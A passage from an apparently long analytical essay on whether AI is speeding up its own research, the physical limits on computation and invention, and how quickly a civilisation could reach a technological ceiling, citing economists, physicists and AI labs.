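The conclusion depends on the inputs. If the returns to research were 1.89, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for language models, the threshold would fall from 15% a point to about 8%, and the 9% estimate would exceed it. But technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points is about 4% a point, well below either threshold.

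The average may also hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to grow, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the second half of those 16 points, the gain over that half would average about 17% a point, above the threshold. Two members of the team, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

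Chan and colleagues likewise say that productivity gains haven't reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. They cite the same calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, so this isn't independent support.

Passing the threshold might also produce only a temporary spurt. For example, if the low-level code that runs on chips already uses half of what the chips can do, AI can make it at most twice as fast, however good it is at optimization. Progress may also accelerate only on tasks where success is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues think such narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Since METR's tasks are mostly about software, its time horizons could rise quickly while most other abilities improved at the old pace.

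### What the laboratories say about themselves

Much of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from companies that sell AI. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025, and that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. These figures show that researchers use AI far more than before, but they don't measure how much faster research goes, because engineers can merge more code without making proportionally more discoveries.

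Anthropic's index of AI-led research bears more directly on this question. The company divided its research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. The share that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and has published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the individual ratings.

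Anthropic also reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration caused by AI. This is compatible with the rise in AI's share of the work from 1% to 26%. If AI takes over 26% of the work and the remaining 74% takes as long as before, research becomes at most 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed this way, AI would have to take over at least 50% of the work. The actual gain could be larger, because AI also helps with the tasks that people still lead.

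There is some direct evidence of what AI can do in research. Chan and colleagues describe a system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Other AI systems found better solutions to a problem in AI safety research than people did. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. The speed of research may depend more on the tasks AI can't do than on the ones it does well.

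### Did the sceptics predict this better?

*Humanity in the Age of AI*, dated 30 November 2025, gives several reasons to doubt that self-sustaining improvement has begun. Experiments in self-improvement levelled off after one or two rounds, and people conceived every major new design of the previous three years. Companies were also spending more and more on each advance, although self-sustaining improvement should reduce the human effort each one takes. Annual research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion over the period the paper studies. The yearly gain on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

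The conclusion has held up so far, since Cunningham and colleagues still put the feedback below the threshold almost a year later. The evidence for it is weaker, because the gains on MMLU had to shrink once the best models were close to its maximum score, and Epoch's broader index was then rising faster than before 2024. Rising costs don't rule out an explosion either, since the returns parameter for chip research was well above 1 even while its costs rose.

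The paper also charts "observed" progress as a line with no bend. It calculates the line from the growth of training compute and a formula for how compute improves performance. The line would look equally smooth whether or not AI had started to improve itself, so it isn't evidence against a bend.

In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) forecast a slowdown by modelling the history of AI as a series of overlapping logistic curves, one for each wave of technology. They fitted these curves to the number of well-known AI systems built between 1950 and 2023. In their fit, the present wave, based on deep learning, grows fastest around mid-2024 and fades around 2035–2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough. The number of AI papers gives a similar date. They conclude that the singularity is unlikely to come in the foreseeable future.

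The logistic curves account for 99.96% of the variation in the total number of systems. One of the rival models, a log-periodic power law, accounts for 99.95%. This is the kind of curve with accelerating oscillations that Johansen and Sornette used to predict a singularity. A curve that levels off and one that runs towards a critical date therefore fit the same data about equally well.

The estimated date of fastest growth is also unstable. Jin and colleagues fitted separate curves to the systems built by universities, by companies and by the two jointly, and found that growth was fastest in 2017, 2022 and 2021 respectively. If growth was slowing in all three groups by 2023, the overall total could not have been accelerating in 2024 unless systems outside these groups offset the slowdown.

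Neither METR's time horizons nor Epoch's index has slowed since 2024, but this is only weak evidence against the slowdown that Jin and colleagues forecast. They counted systems and papers, and the number of systems could level off while the best ones kept improving. Their curve is also almost straight near its midpoint. It predicts that by October 2026 new systems will be appearing only about 7% more slowly than at the peak, which would be very hard to detect. The forecast can't be properly tested until the 2030s, when the predicted slowdown is much larger.

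Even if they are right about deep learning, the level at which it fades would be the ceiling of only one method. In their fit, the three waves of AI level off after adding about 15, 63 and 1,665 systems. That pattern gives no reason to expect a fourth wave to stop where the third did, so a civilisation that has been on a plateau for ten years could still be several waves behind a much older civilisation.

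## Is there a ceiling on technology?

Physics almost certainly puts a ceiling on how fast a machine can compute, how much it can store and how much energy a civilisation can collect. All of these ceilings are very far above present technology. It is less clear whether a civilisation would ever get near them, or whether it would run out of things to invent if it did.

### How good can one machine be?

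No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second. A message therefore takes about 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy, however good the transmitter is. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross a computer ten centimetres wide, and a very fast processor could do a great deal while waiting that long for data from the other side.

Other limits concern the energy and information inside a machine.

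| Limit | Formula | Example | Theory behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit | kT ln 2 | 2.9 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature | thermodynamics |
| Margolus–Levitin limit on operations per second | 2E/(πħ) | 6 × 10^33 for each joule | quantum mechanics |
| Bekenstein's bound on stored bits | 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) | 1.6 × 10^42 for a kilogram in a litre | quantum mechanics and gravity |

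T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), E is the machine's energy in joules, R is its radius in metres, c is the speed of light, k is Boltzmann's constant and ħ is the reduced Planck constant.

Landauer's limit exists because the laws of motion never turn two different states into the same state. When a computer resets a bit to 0, the old value has to leave a trace, either in another bit or in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. Swapping 0 and 1 loses no information, so it doesn't have to use up any energy. Lloyd gives this example in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* to explain why John von Neumann was wrong to guess, in the 1950s, that Landauer's limit applies to every logical operation. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation using only steps that can be run backwards. Real computers still produce heat, because they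 make errors and have to erase them.

Quantum mechanics limits how many operations a computer can perform each second. A computer performs an operation by changing from one physical state to another that is fully distinct from it. In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, Margolus and Levitin showed that a system's energy limits how many such changes it can make each second. Adding processors without adding energy doesn't raise the limit, because a thousand processors sharing the same energy would each run at a thousandth of the speed.

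Bekenstein's bound limits how many distinct states a region of a given size and energy can have, and therefore how many bits it can store. Black holes reach this bound, and ordinary matter stays below it.

Lloyd applies such limits to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all the energy in its mass (E = mc²) were used for computation, it could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. It could store about 2 × 10^31 bits. This is far below Bekenstein's bound because Lloyd counts only the states of the radiation that would fill the litre. He finds that including other kinds of particle would raise the figure only slightly.

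An AI chip of the mid-2020s performs a few times 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. Ordinary computers are much slower than the ultimate laptop because almost all their energy stays in the mass of their particles and does no computing. They also use many electrons to store a bit that one particle could hold.

Nobody is likely to build the ultimate laptop. Its contents would be a plasma at almost 600 million degrees. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's total output. Lloyd warns that engineers may never attain these limits.

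He also considers a machine that leaves its atoms intact and stores one bit on each nucleus. It could perform about 10^40 operations a second. That is over 10^21 times as fast as today's chips, even if each of their arithmetic operations counts as a thousand logical ones. But reading its memory would be slow. At a trillion bits a second, a computer with 10^23 bits would need more than 3,000 years to read everything once.

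A civilisation at the limit would also have to choose its machines according to what it wanted to do, because no single design is best for everything. Squeezing the ultimate laptop into a black hole would leave its maximum speed unchanged but cut its memory to 4 × 10^16 bits, because Bekenstein's bound shrinks with the radius. However, signals would cross it in about the time one bit takes to change, which suits calculations whose steps depend on one another.

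### How much can a civilisation compute altogether?

A civilisation can get around a limit per kilogram by using more kilograms. Its total capacity is finite only if the matter and energy it can reach are finite, which depends on how the universe expands.

In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman calculate how much energy a civilisation could collect in a universe whose expansion keeps accelerating. Galaxies beyond a horizon about 14 billion light years away recede faster than light, so no spacecraft from here can ever reach them. Krauss and Starkman imagine a civilisation that sends out self-replicating machines at almost the speed of light, which turn the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. Radiation from machines more than halfway to the horizon never gets back, so the civilisation can use only an eighth of the volume within the horizon. The expansion also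 stretches the returning radiation, which loses seven-eighths of its energy on average. That leaves 1/64 of the energy within the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10^67 joules.

How much computation this energy allows depends on temperature. In an accelerating universe, even empty space has a temperature, about 3 × 10^−30 kelvins, and a computer has to spend energy to stay colder than its surroundings. At that temperature, Landauer's formula gives 2.6 × 10^−53 joules per bit, so the civilisation could process about 1.35 × 10^120 bits in its entire future. If it left computers near the matter they use and had them send home only their results, it would process about a sixth as much. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd estimates that the observable universe can have performed at most a similar number of operations since the Big Bang.

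This total is less certain than the limits on a single machine. The speed of light and the Margolus–Levitin limit follow from relativity and quantum mechanics, which have passed a century of tests. Lloyd's black-hole computer is more speculative, since he says that we can't know whether it would work without a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists don't have. The total for a civilisation depends on how dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, behaves in the very distant future. Krauss and Starkman assume that its density stays constant. The total would be much smaller if the density grows, but a civilisation could reach more matter than they calculate if it fades away.

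The calculation might also not apply to computers that never erase anything, since it assumes that every bit takes a minimum amount of energy. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) recounts a debate about this between the physicist Freeman Dyson, who hoped that life could continue for ever, and Krauss and Starkman. Krauss and Starkman accepted that computing without using energy is possible in theory, but objected that a computer can't erase information this way. Dyson answered that analogue computers might avoid their limit, though Lloyd says that computers working with continuous quantities face similar limits to digital ones.

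Even if it never erased information, a computer with a fixed amount of memory couldn't keep having new thoughts forever. With N bits of memory, it has 2^N possible states, so it must eventually return to a state it has already been in, and from then on it repeats itself. With a large memory, this would take an extremely long time.

### Why might progress stop much lower?

An intelligence explosion could end long before it reaches any of these limits. Ord distinguishes several ceilings that AI might meet, and the table adds what could raise each one.

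| What sets the ceiling | What could raise it |
|---|---|
| the best possible silicon chip | another kind of hardware |
| the best possible neural network | another kind of algorithm |
| missing training data | new experiments and experience |
| flaws in the AI that started the explosion | starting again with a different design |
| the matter and energy around one star | expansion to other stars |
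| the limits of reasoning itself | nothing |

The last ceiling is lower than people sometimes imagine. A perfect reasoner would still need experiments to learn facts about the world. It could lose a game if its opponent started with a large enough advantage, and it couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead. For example, if small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate extend the forecast by only 20 days.

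A civilisation would also gain resources slowly once it had used those of its first star. If it expands at a steady speed, the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time, so doubling the time multiplies the volume by eight. Exponential growth would soon overtake that. If some kinds of intelligence need the resources of a whole galaxy, a civilisation would have to wait a long time to develop them, however quickly it exhausted the ideas available around its first star.

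Ord points out that an explosion can also slow down because the AI system's growing size or complexity hinders further progress. The explosion might then stop before finding the best design of any kind. Different explosions could therefore end at different levels, and a civilisation couldn't tell from a plateau which ceiling it had reached. A society that had built the best possible neural networks might think it had finished, even though a different algorithm would have taken it much further on the same chips.

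Most of the ceilings in the table stop only one line of research, and a million years is enough time to start another. This complicates the ceiling premise of age equivalence.

### Is the ceiling just above us?

Some researchers put a permanent ceiling much closer. Antonio Gelis-Filho, a public policy researcher in Brazil, argues that every civilisation meets a "universal limit to technological development" and that this limit is not far above our present level. In *Why haven't we found intelligent alien civilizations?*, Feehly reports that Gelis-Filho has two main reasons.

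One is the rising cost of experiments. The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, cost $4.75 billion to build, and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, will cost an estimated $18–20 billion. Gelis-Filho expects that physicists will eventually need experiments at energies their technology can't produce, and that only those experiments could provide the knowledge to build better technology. He calls this an "uncrossable gap". He also points out that scientists developed the theory of evolution, electromagnetism, relativity and quantum mechanics between 1830 and 1930, but by 2024 still had no theory that unified physics.

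His other reason comes from the archaeologist Joseph Tainter, who studied the collapse of complex societies. In Tainter's account, a society solves problems by adding specialists, institutions and infrastructure. Each addition brings less benefit than the last but still needs upkeep, so the society eventually collapses under a war or drought it could once have survived. Gelis-Filho thinks many civilisations elsewhere may have collapsed in this way before they reached the limits set by physics.

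The gap exists in at least one place. Physicists expect quantum gravity to become strong at the Planck energy, which is about 10^15 times the energy of a collision in the Large Hadron Collider. With the same magnets, a ring-shaped collider's energy is proportional to its circumference, so a Planck-energy collider would have a circumference of roughly 2,500 light years.

But a ceiling on experiments in fundamental physics would not necessarily limit technology. If an effect appears only in a machine larger than most of the distances between stars, engineers probably can't use it in anything smaller. Transistors and lasers were invented after 1930, but they apply quantum mechanics that physicists already had by then. Cost isn't yet much of a barrier either, since building the collider took less than 0.01% of a year's world output.

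Tainter's theory is better at explaining why a society collapses than why technology should have a maximum. Western Europe lost much of Rome's engineering, but Europeans later surpassed it. Over a million years, a civilisation could collapse and recover many times.

Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, proposes a similar limit. He bases it on "radical mundanity", the principle that the least exciting explanation is usually right. In his account, other civilisations may be well ahead of ours, but none has made another leap comparable to harnessing electricity, and none comes close to collecting the whole energy output of a star. The limit comes from physics, so it should be the same for every civilisation, whatever its biology or society.

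To show that progress is already slowing, Corbet cites a study which found that papers and patents have become less "disruptive". He also points to the slowing of Moore's law and of growth in the fastest supercomputers, and to the fall in energy use per head in the United States since 1979. He doubts that answering the great open questions in physics will transform technology. For instance, nobody knows what technology could come from finding out what dark matter consists of.

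The fall in energy use is weak evidence for a limit on technology, because since 1979 Americans have acquired the internet, mobile phones and cheap gene sequencing while using less energy each. It does support Corbet's narrower point that a civilisation with a stable population may have no reason to collect all the energy of a star. The average paper can also become less disruptive without the number of disruptive papers falling, because scientists now publish far more papers.

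The slowing of Moore's law is better evidence, but it concerns one kind of hardware that is still very far from Lloyd's limits. Corbet accepts that the slowdown may be temporary and says a fundamental limit must come eventually. That is very likely true, but it is no reason to think the limit is near.

Corbet briefly mentions waste heat, which is a more definite obstacle on a planet's surface. If human energy use grew by 1% a year, in roughly 900 years it would release as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. Energy use on Earth would have to stop growing long before computing reached any limit. But this limits only how much energy people use in one place, and a civilisation could move its machines into space or make them more efficient.

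The principle that humanity isn't special, which both writers rely on, is a poor guide to where the ceiling is. Corbet expects almost all civilisations to be on the plateau if they typically last much longer than our technology has existed. Humanity is still climbing towards it, so by his account we would be living at an unusual time.

The absence of visible aliens doesn't establish a low ceiling either. Corbet considers probes that spread at a thousandth of the speed of light, which he thinks suits a modest level of technology. At that speed they could cross the Galaxy in about 100 million years, less than 1% of its age. He therefore also has to assume that civilisations lose interest in exploring after meeting perhaps a hundred others like themselves, or fear what self-replicating probes might become. This assumption would fail if even one civilisation kept exploring, and Corbet admits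 that it may be the weakest link in his argument.

Gelis-Filho and Corbet make claims that evidence could refute. A confirmed signal from a powerful, long-lasting beacon or the discovery of a structure built around a star would show that the ceiling is higher than Corbet thinks. According to Feehly, a sudden leap in knowledge that let humanity expand to the stars would refute Gelis-Filho's claim.

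Wong and Bartlett describe civilisations that give up growth to avoid burning out, but this limit need not be permanent either. In a caption reproduced by Yirka (2022), they don't rule out "some kind of channel" that would let a civilisation grow to the scale of a galaxy.

### Does invention ever run out?

Even with limits on speed and energy, a civilisation would have an enormous number of things it could build. Some writers think this number is effectively endless.

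In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, Wolfram compares technology to mining. People find something that a natural system or a computer program already does, then connect it to a human purpose. For example, they knew about magnetic rocks before they had any use for magnetism, which they later applied in compasses, motors and computer memory. In Wolfram's account, the mine consists of all possible computations, so it is infinite.

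Wolfram's main reason for expecting surprises to continue is computational irreducibility, the idea that some processes have no shortcut. One of his examples is rule 30, a program that starts with a row of black and white squares and uses a very simple rule to produce each new row from the one above. The resulting pattern is irregular enough to serve as a source of random numbers. As far as anyone knows, the only general way to find the thousandth row is to work out the 999 before it. Wolfram says that people still don't understand even fairly basic things about the program.

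Wolfram argues that irreducible processes always contain pockets of regularity, where a shortcut works. Without them, nobody could plan anything. The laws of science describe such pockets, and engineers rely on these pockets because they can predict what will happen there. An endless supply of irreducible processes would also contain an endless supply of pockets.

His wider theory, that the physical universe arises from the collection of all possible computations, is speculative, and most physicists haven't adopted it. The claim that questions never run out doesn't depend on it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Mathematicians will therefore always have questions of this kind that their methods can't answer, however good those methods become.

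It is harder to say whether the answers would be useful. Wolfram expects people to develop new purposes as they explore, so a program with no use today might later count as art or solve an engineering problem that nobody has yet. This seems plausible, but new purposes don't imply greater power to achieve old ones. A civilisation could keep finding new uses for magnetism without being able to travel any faster.

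Wolfram does foresee a possible end. He thinks a mind that spread through enough of this space of computations would lose whatever made it a particular mind, and in that sense would cease to exist, even though most of the space would still be unexplored.

kaarelh, in *thinking (ever better) will continue*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. The essay argues that "how should one think?" is an infinite problem, and that building useful technologies is another. Mathematics shows no sign of running out of interesting questions. Advanced minds would also care about their intellectual projects for their own sake, so history is unlikely to consist of a period of working things out followed by a period of enjoying the results. On this view there is no finished superintelligence, just as there is no finished mathematics.

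Results in computer science support this view for some problems and not for others. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that certain problems have no fastest program, because for any program that solves one of them, another is far faster on all but a finite number of cases. However, he had to construct such problems specially. For a more ordinary task, sorting a million names, any method that compares two names at a time needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, which von Neumann devised in 1945, never needs more than 19 million, so no other method of this kind could reduce the worst-case number of comparisons by more than about 2.5%.

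There are certainly too many possible designs to test them all. Proteins, for example, are chains of amino acids, and living things mostly use 20 kinds. The number of possible chains of 93 amino acids exceeds the limit of 1.35 × 10^120 bits that Krauss and Starkman set for a civilisation, so no civilisation could test every chain of that length, even if each test took only one bit. Many useful proteins are several times as long.

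But a huge space doesn't guarantee continued progress. Suppose a civilisation tries designs at random and scores each one. The nth design has a 1 in n chance of being the best so far, so the expected number of records after n trials is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

| Designs tried | Expected number of records |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.5 |
| 1 million | 14.4 |
| 1 billion | 21.3 |
| 1.35 × 10^120 | 277 |

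Records never stop, but they become extremely rare. After a billion trials, the civilisation has to reach a trillion to expect another seven records. Researchers can do much better than random search, because a good theory lets them dismiss most designs without testing them. But they will still usually find it harder to beat the best design as it improves.

How much a late record matters depends on how the scores are spread. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of the first thousand designs will score about 0.999 on average, and all later records together can add only about another 0.001. If instead there is no maximum score, and one design in 100 scores above 10, one in 10,000 above 100, and so on, each new record will on average be twice as high as the previous one, however late it comes.

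This gives a simple version of Erickson's picture, in which discoveries become rarer and usually smaller, but a large one can still come near the end. His example is a civilisation that designs its own genes for intelligence. Its people might stay equally intelligent for many generations, until an unexpected discovery made the next generation much smarter. Whether that can happen depends on how much better the best possible genes are than those in use, and the civilisation can't know this for sure.

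### What do the two sides disagree about?

In *What might we infer about optimized futures?*, Vinding argues that even if there is hidden potential far beyond what known physics allows, a civilisation would presumably discover it eventually and then exhaust it too. The limits might be more extreme than we think, but there would still be limits. He thinks the claim that there are no limits is bolder than the claim that there are, and has less evidence behind it.

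This is a good argument for any finite stock of discoveries. It doesn't refute Wolfram, because a civilisation can eventually discover every item in an infinite stock without exhausting it, just as someone who counts for ever reaches every whole number but never a last one. Vinding's point is stronger for particular quantities, such as computing power, data storage, the speed of travel and the strength of materials. He claims only that technology is at least somewhat likely, perhaps more than 10% likely, to reach a practical optimum in such areas.

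kaarelh concedes much of this, accepting that energy use and the number of operations per second may rise in a burst and then grow slowly or decline. The essay even allows that something similar could happen to intelligence. Vinding, for his part, includes algorithms and knowledge among the things that might keep changing after hardware has settled at its optimum. Both can therefore accept a future in which machines stop getting faster and mathematicians keep proving new theorems.

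Performance can also have a ceiling even if engineers never run out of new designs. They could keep inventing electric generators forever, but the best large ones already turn about 99% of the mechanical energy they receive into electricity, so no future generator can be much more efficient. Age equivalence requires only a ceiling on performance in the abilities that people want to compare.

The remaining disagreement is about software. Once hardware can no longer improve, better algorithms might still make a civilisation much more capable. Vinding thinks algorithms may eventually converge on a narrow range of best solutions. kaarelh believes that one can always think much better, and guesses that the end of thinking is more than ten billion years away at the pace of 2024. Neither has measurements to support these expectations, and the examples of sorting and Blum's problems suggest that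 whether algorithms can keep improving depends on the task.

In one sense, software must have a ceiling too. A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so for any task with a definite measure of success, at least one of them does best. But there are more possible programs of 400 bits, or about 50 typed characters, than bits that Krauss and Starkman think a civilisation can ever process. A civilisation may be able to prove that it has the best program for a simple task such as sorting. For harder tasks, it might run out of energy before it found the best program, or it might already be using that program and have no way to tell.

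## How long would it take to reach a ceiling?

Published figures for how long a civilisation needs to reach the limits of technology range from about 250 years to ten million years, all far longer than ten years. This is weaker evidence against age equivalence than it seems, because most of the long figures are safe margins that writers chose for other arguments.

### Margins that look like estimates

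Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, propose that we see no aliens because most of them are dormant. Computation takes less energy as the universe cools, so a patient civilisation would gather resources and then wait to use them. The proposal requires civilisations to have mastered the laws of nature and their uses, for which "more than a million years of technological development ought to be enough". They give no calculation for this figure but hardly need one, because they have in mind head starts of as much as a billion years, and their argument would still hold if mastery took a hundred million.

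The economist Robin Hanson gives a similar figure in a 2022 post about alien wars, collected in *Our Future*. He writes that expanding civilisations would probably have nearly the best technology possible after a few million years. That is again short compared with the roughly one billion years before we would meet such a civilisation in his model. In *Once we can see them, it's too late*, Aaronson recounts an earlier conversation in which Hanson allowed "10 million or so years", but only for the technology for spreading through space, and only for civilisations that don't destroy themselves or settle down quietly first. Aaronson calls ten million years an eyeblink on cosmological timescales. One of his readers objected that it isn't an eyeblink for the Milky Way, which is only about 100,000 light years across.

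All of these figures are consistent with a civilisation reaching the ceiling in ten years or in 900,000, so they don't help us choose between the two.

Krauss and Starkman argue from physics that Moore's law can't continue for more than 600 years in any civilisation. They don't show the arithmetic, but it is easy to reconstruct. Their limit on the total information a civilisation can ever process is 1.35 × 10^120 bits, and reaching it from a single bit takes 399 doublings. At 18 months each, that is 599 years. Starting from one of today's AI chips gives about 470 years. In practice, growth would have to stop much sooner, because most of the energy in their total is billions of light years away and nobody could collect it in 600 years.

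### Where the 250 years come from

The shortest estimate is the only one calculated by dividing the gap between current computers and the ceiling by a rate of progress. Lloyd compared a computer from about 2000, which performed 10^10 operations a second, with his ultimate laptop, which would perform 5.4 × 10^50. The gap is about forty orders of magnitude, or 133 doublings. At two years per doubling, closing it would take 266 years, which Lloyd gives as 250. He adds that Moore's law seems "highly unlikely" to continue for that long.

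Vinding writes that humanity could reach the end state of information processing in "perhaps 250 years at most", if current growth rates persist and present physics is roughly right. "At most" is too strong, because it would take longer if progress slows, as Moore's law has.

The table repeats the calculation starting from an AI chip of the mid-2020s, which performs about 5 × 10^18 logical operations a second if each arithmetic operation counts as a thousand logical ones. It uses three ceilings: Lloyd's ultimate laptop, Lloyd's other machine that leaves its atoms intact, and an arbitrary practical ceiling a million times faster than today's chips.

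| Ceiling, operations a second | Doublings needed | Time at 2 years each | Time at 3 months each | Doubling time that would finish in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 × 10^50 | 106 | 213 years | 27 years | 34 days |
| 10^40 | 71 | 142 years | 18 years | 52 days |
| 5 × 10^24 | 20 | 40 years | 5 years | 6 months |

Lowering the ceiling by more than ten orders of magnitude, from the first row to the second, shortens the wait by only a third, whereas making each doubling eight times as fast shortens it eightfold. The wait therefore depends more on how fast a civilisation can keep improving its machines than on the exact limits of physics. To reach the ceiling within a decade, it would have to double the speed of its best hardware every five to seven weeks, unless the practical ceiling is very low. METR's time horizons have recently doubled about every three months, but they measure what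 AI can do, and chips improve much more slowly.

A computer's memory might also come close to its practical limit more than a century before its speed does. Lloyd notes that in the fifty years before his paper, the number of bits that fit in a given area rose by a factor of 10^8, to about one per square micrometre. Another increase of that size would shrink each bit to about the width of an atom, which he thought possible within another fifty years.

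Software could improve faster than either. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) sketch a rapid scenario in which AI improves its own algorithms about eightfold a year for ten years, or a billionfold in total. They accept that this feedback must eventually level off, but think the limit is very far away. By their rough estimate, language models need about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain does, and the best possible algorithms would probably need much less than a brain.

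### Three centuries in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that once AI systems match human researchers, a century's worth of technological progress in ten years is more likely than not. They don't estimate when technology as a whole would reach a ceiling.

They use the economists' equation from the earlier section. Following Bloom and colleagues, they set λ to 0.75 and use the corresponding whole-economy estimate of β, 2.4. If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology improves by 1.25% a year in this model, so a century of ordinary progress multiplies it by about 3.5. Fitting that century into a decade would require a roughly 600-fold increase in research effort. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. Technology then improves about 50-fold, equivalent to a little more than 300 years of progress at the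 old rate.

Even at that pace, a civilisation could still be well short of a ceiling after ten years. A ceiling a million times the present level on the same measure would be about 1,100 years of ordinary progress away, and reaching it would take about 37 years. The equation also has no ceiling in it, so it can't describe how progress would slow near one.

### How the last gap closes

That slowdown matters most for age equivalence. Suppose a civilisation has a gap between its technology and the ceiling on the day of its singularity, and compare two ways the gap could shrink over t years.

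| Years after the singularity | Gap shrinks as e^(−t) | Gap shrinks as 1/(1 + t/10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% left | 91% left |
| 10 | 0.005% left | 50% left |
| 100 | practically nothing | 9% left |
| 1,000 | practically nothing | 1% left |
| 1,000,000 | practically nothing | 0.001% left |

Both civilisations approach the same ceiling, and both have practically reached it after a million years. The one whose gap to the ceiling shrinks exponentially has practically reached it after only ten years, so age equivalence holds. The other, whose gap shrinks more slowly, still has half the distance to go at that age, so age equivalence fails.

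In the exponential case, research closes the same fraction of the remaining gap every year. In the slower case, that fraction shrinks in proportion to the gap, from 10% a year at the start to 5% when half the gap is left and 0.1% when 1% is left.

Random search, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 as in the earlier example, produces the slower pattern, because the best of n designs falls short of 1 by 1/(n + 1) on average. A civilisation that tests one design every ten years will follow the right-hand column. To follow the exponential column, it has to multiply its total number of tests by about 2.7 every year, reaching about 22,000 tests in ten years. An intelligence explosion might make that growth possible, because more researchers can run more tests. A steady rate of one test every four hours would leave the same gap after ten years. The time needed to get close to the ceiling therefore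 depends on how long a test takes and how many tests can run at once. The capped growth equation can't be used to estimate that time, because it covers the last stretch in about half an hour only by leaving out every delay.

How much a remaining gap matters depends on whether it is measured in operations per second or in doublings. If half the gap in operations per second is left, the older civilisation's computers are about twice as fast, which many people would call practically equal. If half of the 106 doublings are left, they are about 10^16 times as fast. The disadvantage under the slower curve is therefore small on the first measure but hopeless on the second. Under the exponential curve, the computers are practically equal on either measure, because 0.005% of 106 doublings is a difference in speed of about a third of one per cent.

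### What can't faster thinking hurry?

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* accepts that automating AI research could quickly make AI systems far better than human experts, but asks whether a shortage of extremely able workers is the main thing holding technology back. If it isn't, a civilisation with as much thinking capacity as it wanted could still spend most of its time waiting on whatever else limits progress.

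Some experiments depend on processes that researchers can't speed up. To learn whether a drug is safe over twenty years of use, they have to follow patients for twenty years or find a reliable early sign of harm. Finding that sign requires data from at least one group of people already followed for that long.

*Construction.* An advanced chip spends about three months in the factory. At that rate, a civilisation would get 40 generations of chips in ten years, which is about how long the Large Hadron Collider took to build. To cover the 106 doublings to the ultimate laptop in that time, each generation would have to be more than six times as fast as the last.

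Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts of power. If that doubled every year, it would pass the rate at which the Earth absorbs sunlight in under 13 years and match the Sun's whole output in 44 years.

*Signals.* Light takes nearly 17 minutes to cross a shell of computers as wide as the Earth's orbit. To a mind that runs a million times as fast as a person's, that would feel like more than thirty years. But ten years allows about 300,000 crossings, so the delay makes close teamwork difficult but doesn't stop research around one star. The nearest other star is just over four light years away, so a civilisation could send a question there and get one answer within its first decade.

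If each instrument can be built only with the help of the one before, they have to be built in sequence, however many workers there are. A hundred instruments would then take over eight years at a month each, or a century at a year each.

Even if these delays take up only a small share of research time, they can rule out a ten-year finish. In the earlier example, the ceiling is 3,000 years of ordinary progress away. If AI does everything instantly except the waiting, and waiting makes up 10% of those years, the civilisation needs 300 years to reach the ceiling. If waiting makes up 1%, it needs 30. To finish in ten years, it has to cut waiting to about a third of one per cent of the original 3,000 years.

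MacAskill and Moorhouse test two of these obstacles. For equipment and manual work, they assume that thinking accounts for 70% of research effort and physical inputs for 30%. If the physical inputs stay fixed, thinking has to grow about 43% faster to maintain the same long-run rate of progress. To allow for this, they assume that fitting a century of progress into a decade takes a ten-thousandfold increase in research effort rather than a thousandfold one. This allowance may be too small, because in their formula enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment, while in practice some measurements can't be made without the right instrument.

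To model steps that happen in sequence, they assume that the pace of progress rises only with the logarithm of the number of researchers. Ten million times as many researchers then make progress about 13 times as fast. They concede that this is so close to tenfold that their case "no longer seems clear", especially if ideas also get harder to find. The result is much worse for age equivalence, because a hundredfold speed-up in the same model would take about 10^57 times as many researchers.

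### Simulations

The most ambitious reply is to move research into a computer, where simulated time can run faster than real time. Spigler (2018), in *The Temporal Singularity*, imagines civilisations of artificial researchers living in simulated worlds. He points out that AI systems already learn video games this way, processing thousands of frames a second on an ordinary desktop computer, while people play at 15 to 60. If such a civilisation ran 100,000 times faster than real time, it would have a million years to think in ten years outside.

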